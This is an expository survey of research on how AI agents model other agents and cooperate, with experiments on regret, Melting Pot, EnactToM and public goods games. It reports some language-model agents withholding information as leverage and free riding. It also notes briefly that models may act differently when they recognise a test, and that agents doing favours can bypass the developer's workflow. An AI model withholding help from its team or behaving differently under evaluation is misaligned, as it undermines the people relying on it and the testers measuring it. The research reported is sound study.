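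Each step back from the last round requires another layer of knowledge. To defect in round ten, Row only has to know that round ten is the last. To defect in round nine for this reason, Row also has to know that Column knows round ten is the last. For round eight, Row has to know that Column knows that Row knows it. If the shared knowledge has fewer layers than the game has rounds, the argument doesn't reach the first round.

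The same thing happens with levels of reasoning, for example when a level-0 agent plays tit-for-tat and an agent at each higher level best responds to the agent one level below.

| Level of both agents | First round in which they defect | Each agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

An agent gains 0.5 by reasoning one level deeper than the other instead of matching it, while the other loses 1.5. Each therefore has a reason to think further, but both lose if they both do.

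People rarely follow the argument all the way. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) reports that 10–20% of people typically still cooperate in the final round of such games. He also tested 25 language models in games they knew would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, much like level 1 in the table. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round, which is consistent with either complete backward induction or treating each round as a separate game. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso acknowledges that the model may value cooperation for its own sake or may not have applied the argument.

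Models may also respond to the type of game without reasoning through its rounds. Teo studied Qwen 2.5 models, an older open family, in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory suggests, but they didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo also cites studies in which reasoning models contributed less than other models, but this doesn't show that they used backward induction.

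A tester has to check whether the players know when the game will end before judging their choices. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of itself on this point. The first version compared the models' steady cooperation with the prediction for a game of known length, but nobody had told the models the length. When players don't know when the game will end, cooperating with a player who reciprocates can be rational.

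### Choosing a depth

An extra layer of reasoning is worth computing only if it can change what the agent does, which it can't in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When it can, order 1 is a reasonable starting point with software not designed to model other agents. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent usually treated both a simple planning program and a conventionally trained agent as order 0, and order 1 is the best response to order 0. With people, it makes sense to consider orders 0 to 2, since experiments suggest that people seldom reason further in games.

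If the agents will meet many times, the agent can estimate the other's depth of reasoning from its behaviour. It should include some randomness in case the other is doing the same. If they meet only once, there is no time to learn, so training against a mixture of depths is safer than training against only one, as Cui and colleagues found with their agent that imitates people.

It is often easier to make the recursion unnecessary. A rule to keep left, or a signal from one driver, would have saved the two drivers whatever order of reasoning each used. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, no fixed depth of reasoning protects cooperation for long, because the other agent can gain by reasoning one step further. A developer who controls the setting would do better to leave the number of rounds open, so that the agents have no known last round to reason back from.

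## Testing whether an agent has the capability

A developer who has given an agent some way to model others still has to find out whether it works. A high team score isn't enough, because an agent can earn one by being fast, by having a skilled partner, or by following a private convention from self-play. Correct answers about what others believe aren't enough either, because the agent may ignore those beliefs when it acts. A sound test has four steps:

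1. Choose a task in which the best policy depends on who the other agents are.
2. Keep some of those agents out of training and use them only in the test.
3. Score the agent's predictions and its actions separately.
4. If the agent fails, change what it knows or what it has to do, to find out whether poor understanding was the cause.

### Prediction error and regret

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) defines separate scores for literal and functional theory of mind. The literal score is a loss that measures the distance between the other agent's actions and the tested agent's predictions of them. In the paper's experiments, this is the percentage of moves the tested agent predicts wrongly. Testers can apply the same definition to predictions of goals, beliefs or emotions if they can measure how far a prediction is from the truth.

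The functional score is a regret, meaning the reward an agent misses by not playing its best response:

functional regret = sum over all rounds of (reward from the best response − reward the agent received)

Dividing the total loss by the number of rounds gives the average loss per round. In complex tasks, the best response may be unknown. Testers can then compare the total rewards of agents that face the same partner, because the best response earns the same total for each of them.

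Riemer and colleagues also calculate what the agent would have lost if it had chosen the best response to its own predictions. If that loss is small and the actual regret is large, the agent's predictions were good enough, but it didn't use them.

Prediction error can be a poor guide to regret even for an agent that always acts on its predictions. In the assurance game, Row should choose C when the chance that Column chooses C is above 0.52. Suppose Row estimates this chance at 0.6 and chooses C. If the true chance is 0.95, Row's estimate is off by 35 percentage points, but Row loses nothing. If the true chance is 0.4, the estimate is off by only 20 points, but Row loses 0.26 per round.

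### Checking that the task requires adaptation

Before testing any agent, a tester can check whether the task rewards adapting to the other agent. Riemer and colleagues suggest drawing two partners at random, finding the best response to one, and calculating how much that policy loses against the other.

In this example of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Each opponent has one move that they always play, and equal numbers of opponents play rock, paper and scissors. Paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock. The table shows paper's score against each type of opponent.

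| Opponent always plays | Best possible reward | Reward from paper | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The average regret is 1.0 per round, which is large in a game where the best possible reward is 1. It would be 1.5 without the cases where both draws produce the same opponent. A player that picks its moves at random also has an average regret of 1.0 per round, so an agent with a regret near 1.0 is doing no better than chance.

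The same calculation gives 0.525 for the assurance game if half of all Columns always choose C and half always choose D. For a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives 0, because defecting is the best response to every partner. A tester who gets 0 needs a different task or different partners.

Part of Riemer and colleagues' study would fail this check. They ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that always cooperate or always defect. Defecting is the best response to both, so an agent can reach zero regret while ignoring its opponent. An agent that keeps cooperating with a cooperator has high regret, but it may understand the opponent perfectly and choose not to exploit it. Adding opponents that play tit-for-tat would keep agents from reaching zero regret while ignoring their opponents, because cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat in a long enough game.

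Passing the check shows that an agent has to learn something about its partner, but this could be just a tally of past moves. A task that tests whether an agent represents beliefs also needs situations in which the partner is mistaken, as in the false-belief test.

### Partners the agent has never met

Melting Pot, developed at DeepMind and Google, is a set of more than 80 tests of how agents perform with unfamiliar co-players (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021). Developers can train their agents in a game's physical environment for as long as they like. For the test, the organisers put these agents in the same environment with a "background population" of other agents, which they trained separately and kept back. The tested agents can't train with this population. Because they already know the environment,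 a drop in performance suggests that the unfamiliar co-players caused it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this design.

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The tests therefore vary the mix:

- In resident mode, the tested agents are in the majority, and the question is whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
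- In visitor mode, they are in the minority and may have to pick up the customs of the agents around them.
- In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same agent. A car that never gives way might do well among polite drivers, but a road full of such cars would jam.

The organisers draw each tested agent independently from the developer's population, which penalises a fixed division of labour. In Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup groups, two of five agents regularly cleaned the river. If testers drew groups of five at random from a population with that mix, about 8% of the groups would have no cleaner. Agents do better if they can notice that nobody is cleaning and start cleaning themselves.

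The main score is the average reward of the tested agents, so an agent can raise it by exploiting the background population, much as the DUOS learning rule exploited naive learners. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how much reward the background agents receive and how evenly they share it. A test of cooperation should include both measures.

Researchers found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar agents than agents trained to maximise their own reward did. This may be because training for the group's reward never exposes agents to others that take advantage of them.

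A public contest in 2023 used four of the games. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 8 of the 23 teams in the final round beat the best earlier method on average across 51 new scenarios. Some of these eight relied on hand-written rules, so it was mostly the programmers who anticipated what others would do, rather than the agents.

The scenarios weren't completely new to the teams, which had received scores on 12 of the 51 and had ten days to adjust their agents. The organisers also designed the background agents to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning the river only when others are cleaning. Success with these unfamiliar agents is better evidence of the capability than success with training partners, but people may behave in ways no designer thought of.

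### Good predictions that a model didn't use

Riemer and colleagues tested language models in 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that always played the same move. They used separate prompts to ask each model to predict the opponent's move and to choose its own. For comparison, they also tested a simple learning program that kept a table of what had happened after each pair of moves.

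| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Loss per round | Loss if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama-2 70B, without chat training | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Table-based program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 70B Chat correctly predicted its opponent's moves but still did only slightly better than chance. Riemer and colleagues report that in their early experiments, common open models chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, so even the best opponent can't exploit it, but it wins only about a third of rounds against an opponent that always plays rock, when always playing paper would win them all.

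This result is dated, since the models are from 2023, but the follow-up experiments are still a good example of how to look for a cause. When the researchers put Mixtral's own predictions into the prompt for its next move, it still lost 0.643 per round. They then told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, what the opponent was about to play. It still lost 0.238 per round, so a lack of information about the opponent can't explain the loss. The table-based program, which had to learn from experience, lost only a little over a third as much.

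DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason, showed the opposite pattern. It lost only 0.074 per round but predicted just 63.7% of its opponents' moves, and it would have lost 0.544 by acting on those predictions. The separate question about the opponent didn't elicit whatever the model used to choose its moves. A tester who only asked for predictions would have overrated Llama-2 and underrated this model.

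The reasoning model was also less reliable against opponents that responded to its moves with tit-for-tat-style strategies. It lost 0.906 per round to them in rock-paper-scissors and did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though it did well in a version of Bach or Stravinsky. Testing an agent with partners that always do the same thing can reveal basic faults, but an agent that succeeds with them may still fail with partners that react.

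### EnactToM

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with actions in a more demanding setting. Its 300 tasks take place in simulated homes, mostly with three agents. The agents can't enter every room, each has some private information, and they can send only a few messages.

In one task, a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. The only agent that knew this couldn't enter the kitchen, and it spent the first 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. Meanwhile, a teammate guessed that the frame belonged on cabinet 40 and asked another agent to put it there. The informed agent didn't send the correct number until the episode was nearly over.

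An attempt succeeds if everything ends up in the required place or state. Afterwards, the researchers asked each agent about the others' knowledge, for example what a teammate would report about whether a cabinet was open. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and two Gemini models, and gave each three attempts per task. These are the averages over the seven models:

| | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: answering | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: answering |
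|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 5.2% | 45.0% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Success in all three attempts | 0% | 16.4% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model solved any hard task in all three attempts, while the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. This comparison requires success in every attempt for the tasks but uses an average for the questions. Averaged across attempts, the models scored 5.2% on the hard tasks and 45.0% on the belief questions. When success in all three attempts is required, the scores are 0% and 16.4%. The gap is large under either standard, but the 0% adds little information to the 5.2%. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it will succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000.

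The way the researchers made the tasks may explain part of the gap. An AI coding agent wrote new tasks after looking at examples of existing ones. For the hard set, 90% of these examples were tasks the target models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. The researchers also usually kept a new task only if a target model failed it with partial information and passed it with full information.

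Keeping only the tasks that models fail selects for poor actions, but not for poor answers to questions about those tasks. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks and correctly answers half of all questions, with no connection between the two. On the tasks a tester keeps, the model will have no successes, but half its answers will be correct. It will appear to have knowledge it can't use, but only because of how the tester chose the tasks.

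On the standard tasks, the average gap almost disappears, and four of the seven models succeeded at the tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. The difference was largest for the two Gemini models. Both answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, but Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39.2% of attempts and Gemini-Flash in 42.5%. The models answered much more accurately on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so the hard tasks probably came with easier questions, which would widen the gap on those tasks further.

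Gemini-Pro also provides the best evidence for Juneja and colleagues' claim. It wasn't one of the three target models whose failures guided the task selection, yet on the hard tasks it answered 63.3% of the questions correctly and succeeded in only 6.7% of attempts. However, the sample may be smaller than the 150 tasks the paper gives for each set, because the overall share of tasks that each model completed in all three attempts is a multiple of 2.5%, which fits 40 tasks. The results show that a model can answer well and act poorly, or the reverse, but not that models generally know more about others than they use.

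The list of mistakes may be more useful to a developer than the scores. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. Agents sent crucial facts too late, used their limited messages on teammates they couldn't reach, and asked others to work in rooms they couldn't enter.

### Finding the cause of a failure

An agent can fail a cooperative task because it misread the situation, lost track of who knew what, planned badly or couldn't carry out its plan. A tester can separate these causes by supplying one missing piece at a time, such as a correct plan, and checking whether the agent then succeeds.

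Juneja and colleagues revealed everyone's private information to all the agents and discarded any task the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information. They also kept advice about coordination, such as whom to ask and whom to tell, out of the private information. When they allowed this advice, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because agents could follow it without working out what anyone else knew.

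*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the causes more finely and tests more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In one example, A, B and C plan to meet at 14:00, 15:00 or 16:00, and all three are free at first. Then B becomes unavailable at 14:00 and C at 15:00, and each tells only A. If asked for the earliest time that seems possible, A should say 16:00, B 15:00 and C 14:00. A model that has read the whole story and answers 16:00 for everyone has solved the scheduling problem but ignored what B and C don't know.

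Each actual test had five people, five meetings and sixteen time slots, with a penalty for moving an existing appointment. In separate requests, each model had to state what each person believed about the calendars and find the best schedule that person could propose. Across 91 stories, Claude stated the beliefs of all 455 people correctly but found the best schedule for only 309 of them (67.9%).

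The control conditions suggest that Claude understood who believed what but had trouble with the optimisation, which is a different skill, so this is probably not another case of knowing without acting. On the 335 scheduling problems that all the models completed in every condition, Claude found the best schedule 232 times from the story alone and 259 times when the researchers supplied the correct beliefs in words. More than half of the remaining 76 answers were workable schedules with a larger penalty than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found the best schedule for all 335 problems in both conditions.

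The scheduling test also provides less evidence about perspective-taking than its 485 cases suggest. Yin and colleagues found that a planner would be right in 466 of them if it ignored what each person knew and always proposed the best schedule for the real calendars. Of the 19 cases that required the person's own view, Gemini solved all 19, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 10 each, and the two smallest models solved none. A tester should look at these 19 cases first, although they come from only six original tasks, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

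In a household version, the model directed two agents that had to find and deliver objects. The table shows how many of 40 episodes each model completed.

| Model | Without help | With correct beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 1 |

Qwen3.5-27B improved when it received the correct beliefs, so errors about beliefs had probably been hurting its performance. Qwen3.5-9B did not improve. Given the correct beliefs, it could say 99% of the time where a person would look for an object, but in 35 of the 40 episodes it kept exploring and never assigned anyone a job. Yin and colleagues ran each episode only once, so the small changes among the top three models mean little.

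The high scores of those three models are consistent with the EnactToM results. In Yin and colleagues' test, a single model could read the full history and direct everyone, whereas each agent in EnactToM had only its own information and a few messages.

A tester can also keep the task the same and change only who knows what. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) does this with a word game, partly because models may have seen many false-belief stories in training. Two players must choose the same word without communicating. For example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

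| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It relates to both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon can only go by their own job, and the tailor can allow for this |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost every time in the first two conditions, while most of the other 13 models did so 20–30% of the time when only one player knew the other's job. In that condition, the player who knew the other's job usually went wrong by failing to account for the other player not knowing theirs. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew.

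In many failed games, the models' written reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but the players still chose different words. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded this reasoning, although it was also one of the models tested. The test also used only ten sets of words, each model played with a copy of itself, and nobody has tested people on the game. Two people who knew nothing about each other might not choose "bicycle", so some of the failures may reflect a different but reasonable idea of which word stands out.

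An agent can also fail a test because of how the task is presented. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents in a Melting Pot game about sharing apples. The models had trouble reading a map made of symbols, so the researchers described each object in words and gave its coordinates. The agents then seemed inclined to cooperate but showed little understanding of how to do it. If the researchers had kept the symbol map, a tester could have blamed poor social skills for failures that came partly from misreading the map.

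If the agent has a separate module for modelling others, the tester can switch it off. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried this with agents that delivered food, medicine and security to city districts. GPT-4o did well with or without the instruction to reason about its teammates. Weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly, and the extra reasoning sometimes made coordination worse. All the models tested are now old, but a developer can run the same comparison on any agent before deciding whether to keep such a module.

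### Testing one property at a time

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that testers should rely less on whole dilemmas, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and more on studies of individual properties of agents. Results from simple games are easy to interpret but difficult to apply elsewhere. In complex simulations, it is hard to tell whether an agent cooperated because of its social abilities or because it reasons well in general.

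The Foundation has three further worries about language models in classic games:

- A model's choices may depend on the story around a game more than on the payoffs.
- The games are famous and probably appear in the training data, so a model may repeat what it has read about them.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, especially if the situation is unlike anything it meets in ordinary use.

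A tester can check for the first two problems by changing the story while keeping the payoffs, and then changing a payoff while keeping the story. In the assurance game, if Column chooses C 60% of the time, Row should choose C, which is worth 0.56 on average, compared with 0.4 for D. If Row's payoff for choosing C alone is then lowered from −0.1 to −2, C is worth −0.2 on average and D is still worth 0.4, so Row should switch to D. An agent that has memorised the usual answer will keep choosing C. It is harder to deal with agents recognising that they are being tested, but they are probably less likely to recognise a test based on ordinary work, such as scheduling meetings, than one based on a famous dilemma.

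The Foundation sorts the properties it considers relevant into five groups. It doesn't label any property good or bad, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where the agent is deployed.

| Group | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Whether the agent prefers to end up ahead of others, and how much it discounts future rewards |
| Modelling itself and others | Whether it can judge who is trustworthy, and what it assumes about agents it knows nothing about |
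| Communication and commitment | Whether it can make a credible promise, and whether it keeps promises that turn out to be costly |
| Norms | Whether it can recognise a group's norms, and whether it follows them |
| Strategy | Whether it looks for changes that benefit everyone, and how easily others can exploit it |

The proposal involves two kinds of research. The first measures whether an agent has a property, using many different tasks so that the result doesn't depend on a single story or game. The second studies how that property affects interactions between agents. Both are necessary, because a score for judging trustworthiness is of little use until researchers know whether agents with higher scores cooperate better.

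Some of these properties are hard to measure separately. For example, how easily others can exploit an agent depends partly on what it assumes about strangers. An agent may also show a property with one group and not with another. The Foundation warns that the apparent motivation of today's models comes largely from training that makes them helpful and harmless, so their scores may be weak evidence about future agents that developers train for other purposes.

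An agent may also score well on separate properties without being cooperative. Qwen3.5-9B could use a person's beliefs to answer a question, but it couldn't organise a household. The Foundation therefore still sees whole scenarios as a useful way to check predictions. A tester could measure the properties of a group of agents, use them to predict whether the group will keep an orchard alive, and then run the game. If the prediction is wrong, the list of properties probably omits an important one or defines one badly.

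## Why better understanding does not always bring cooperation

An agent can predict others well and still fail to cooperate with them. There are three possible causes, and each needs a different remedy:

- **Inability:** the agent can't do something that cooperation requires, such as asking for information in time.
- **Disposition:** the agent could help at no loss to itself, but it doesn't tend to.
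- **Incentives:** the agent would lose by cooperating, so if it is selfish and understands the situation, it defects.

Better understanding can help some agents that are unable to cooperate, but it doesn't change what an agent is disposed to do. It can also make bad incentives more harmful, because an agent that cooperated out of confusion may stop once it sees what it could gain by defecting.

### When helping is free

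A tester can tell inability from disposition by using a game in which agents lose nothing by helping, so that incentives can't explain a refusal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses such a game. Ten copies of one language model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The agents hold 100 pieces of information between them, and every agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times, and a public directory lists who holds what.

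An agent that sends a piece of information keeps its own copy. Only the agent that submits a task earns the $10,000 for it, so sending information does not change the sender's earnings. Every agent has instructions to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

The best policy is to ask for everything missing, send everything requested and submit immediately. An agent asks in one round and submits in the next, so each task takes two rounds and ten agents can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks.

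Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests and the model decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully and the model only had to ask and submit. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a percentage of 204.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
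|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 reached 95% with answers automated, so it was able to ask for information and submit tasks, but it still reached only 15% with requests automated. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they withheld information. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, shared readily but did badly when it had to ask for what it needed.

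The models also wrote private notes before acting. A keyword search found mentions of withholding or leverage in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it could have shared the information freely.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's score in the game and its general capability, measured by people's votes in Chatbot Arena. But with only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

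### Why o3-mini doesn't fit

Withholding explains o3's results better than o3-mini's. With nothing automated, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. When the system made the requests instead, o3-mini's output fell by two-thirds. The automated requests were perfect, so a model just as willing to share as before should have done at least as well.

o3-mini did answer fewer of the automated requests, 76.5%, but this is unlikely to account for the whole fall. In another version of the game, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 57% of requests and still reached 82% of the optimum. Several agents may hold the same piece, so one answer can be enough. o3-mini also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%. That isn't withholding, and it lost the agent its own revenue. Talk of withholding appeared in just 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, even though the runs that supplied those notes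 averaged only 27 tasks.

A plausible explanation is that o3-mini lost track of its own tasks among too many messages. The system sent a request to every listed holder of every missing piece in every round, and the total number of messages rose from roughly 450 to 820. Yadav and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a tester could do so by also automating submission or by sending each request only once.

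Overload may have affected o3 too, since it submitted all of its finished tasks when it had no requests to handle but fewer than half when it did. Its notes are better evidence that it was also unwilling to share. The experiment therefore shows clearly which models can ask and submit, but a low score when requests are automated can come from unwillingness, trouble handling many requests, or both.

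### What helped

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. They spelled out the best policy in three steps, paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared, or hid the other agents' earnings, public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows the change in tasks completed.

| Model | Step-by-step instructions | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
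| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was already close to the optimum, changed by less than 3%.

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which is consistent with o3 having been unwilling to share for free. But the bonus did more than increase sharing: o3 answered only slightly more requests (69%, up from 60%) but submitted far more of its finished tasks (77%, up from 45%). GPT-5-mini gained most from the instructions, although the automated versions had suggested that its problem was withholding. The instructions told agents to send as well as to ask, so they could help whether or not withholding was the problem.

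A developer can try explicit instructions first, since they are easy to add and raised the average output of all eight models. Newer models may also be more willing to help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash carried out about 70% of the favours that other agents asked for and refused about 4%. However, such favours can bypass the workflow that the developer intended.

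### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Helping others usually means giving something up. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pot, the contributor gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token. The contributor loses about 0.77, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

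Before contributing, each agent also chooses between two groups with separate pots. In one group, members can pay 1 token to add 1 to another member's payoff or subtract 3 from it. Free riders in the table are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
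| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment of the same design contributed 18.3 on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse.

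Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model, but the two groups differ in many ways besides reasoning. Only o3-mini played at several levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort. At high effort, more of its agents were free riders and they punished each other more. They earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort, so even this pattern is uncertain.

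The prompts described the rules without giving the agents a goal. o1-mini justified contributing nothing by saying that this maximised its own payoff, which was correct for a single round. It understood the incentives and treated its own payoff as the aim. Llama-3.3-70B more often wrote about the size of the pot and its own influence on other agents.

Psychologists once made a similar claim about people. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more to a shared pot when they had to decide quickly, which suggested that people's first impulse is generous and calculation makes them selfish. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the main time-pressure experiment and found almost no difference when they counted every participant. A difference appeared only when they left out people who had missed the time limit, but the people who answered in time may already have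 been more generous. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to think that deliberation itself makes people selfish.

Language models can also become less cooperative without reasoning at length. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning switched off, cooperated 99% of the time in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when shown one past round, but 25% of the time when shown 80. Three other models stayed at or near 100% throughout. Cooperation also persists in newer models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in the same game for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

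### Similar understanding, different behaviour

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) compared three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer ones that can reason at length (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a scripted player.

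A second game, the harmony game, tested whether the models understood the payoffs. In this game, an agent does better by cooperating whatever the other player does, so even a selfish agent should always cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o sometimes defected to match the other player, although this lowered its own payoff. The newer models cooperated every time.

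In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous player and 18% with an extortionate one. Their better understanding made them more selective, so whether it led to more cooperation depended on the other player.

The newer models behaved differently from one another in the last round. A player who defects against a cooperator in that round gains 2 points and the other player loses 3, with no later round in which to retaliate. Against the generous player, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the other player had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the facial expressions it saw. Anyone who knows which model an agent runs on could use these differences to exploit it.

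The newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' reasoning effort, those models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, which suggests that some of the improvement came from training.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses models from mid-2026 to separate understanding from disposition more directly. An agent can either keep a reward of 0.35 or pay a fee to discover a hidden danger and spare another agent a bad choice. Avoiding the danger is worth 1 in total, which the two agents split. If the fee is 0.10 and the helper's share is 40%, helping leaves the helper 0.05 worse off and the other agent 0.60 better off.

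Five models identified the option with the higher payoff for themselves at least 99.7% of the time. Their assigned goal was their own payoff, but they acted on it very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would lower its payoff by 0.05 and always helped when helping would raise it by 0.05. Across all cases where helping lowered their own payoff, Claude Opus 4.8 helped 46% of the time and Fable 5 helped 98%. In their explanations, these two sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent safe.

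An agent's willingness to help can also vary with the set-up. In a fuller version of the game, agents had to find the danger, write a warning and use the warnings they received. Fable 5 looked for the danger in 56% of cases when looking was free and in 6% when the fee was 0.15. A developer who had seen only the simpler version would have overestimated how much Fable 5 would help.

### When incentives reward defection

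If the rules reward defection, an agent that defects may be doing what its user asked. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In single-round games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) almost always defected. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Gemini defected even without reasoning, so a model doesn't need to reason at length to defect.

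The researchers then changed the rules in ways that game theorists have proved can support cooperation among selfish agents:

- **Repetition:** the same agents meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners each round but can see their partner's recent record.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a mediator choose for them, under a plan that everyone can read. The mediator might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect otherwise.
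- **Contracts:** agents can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

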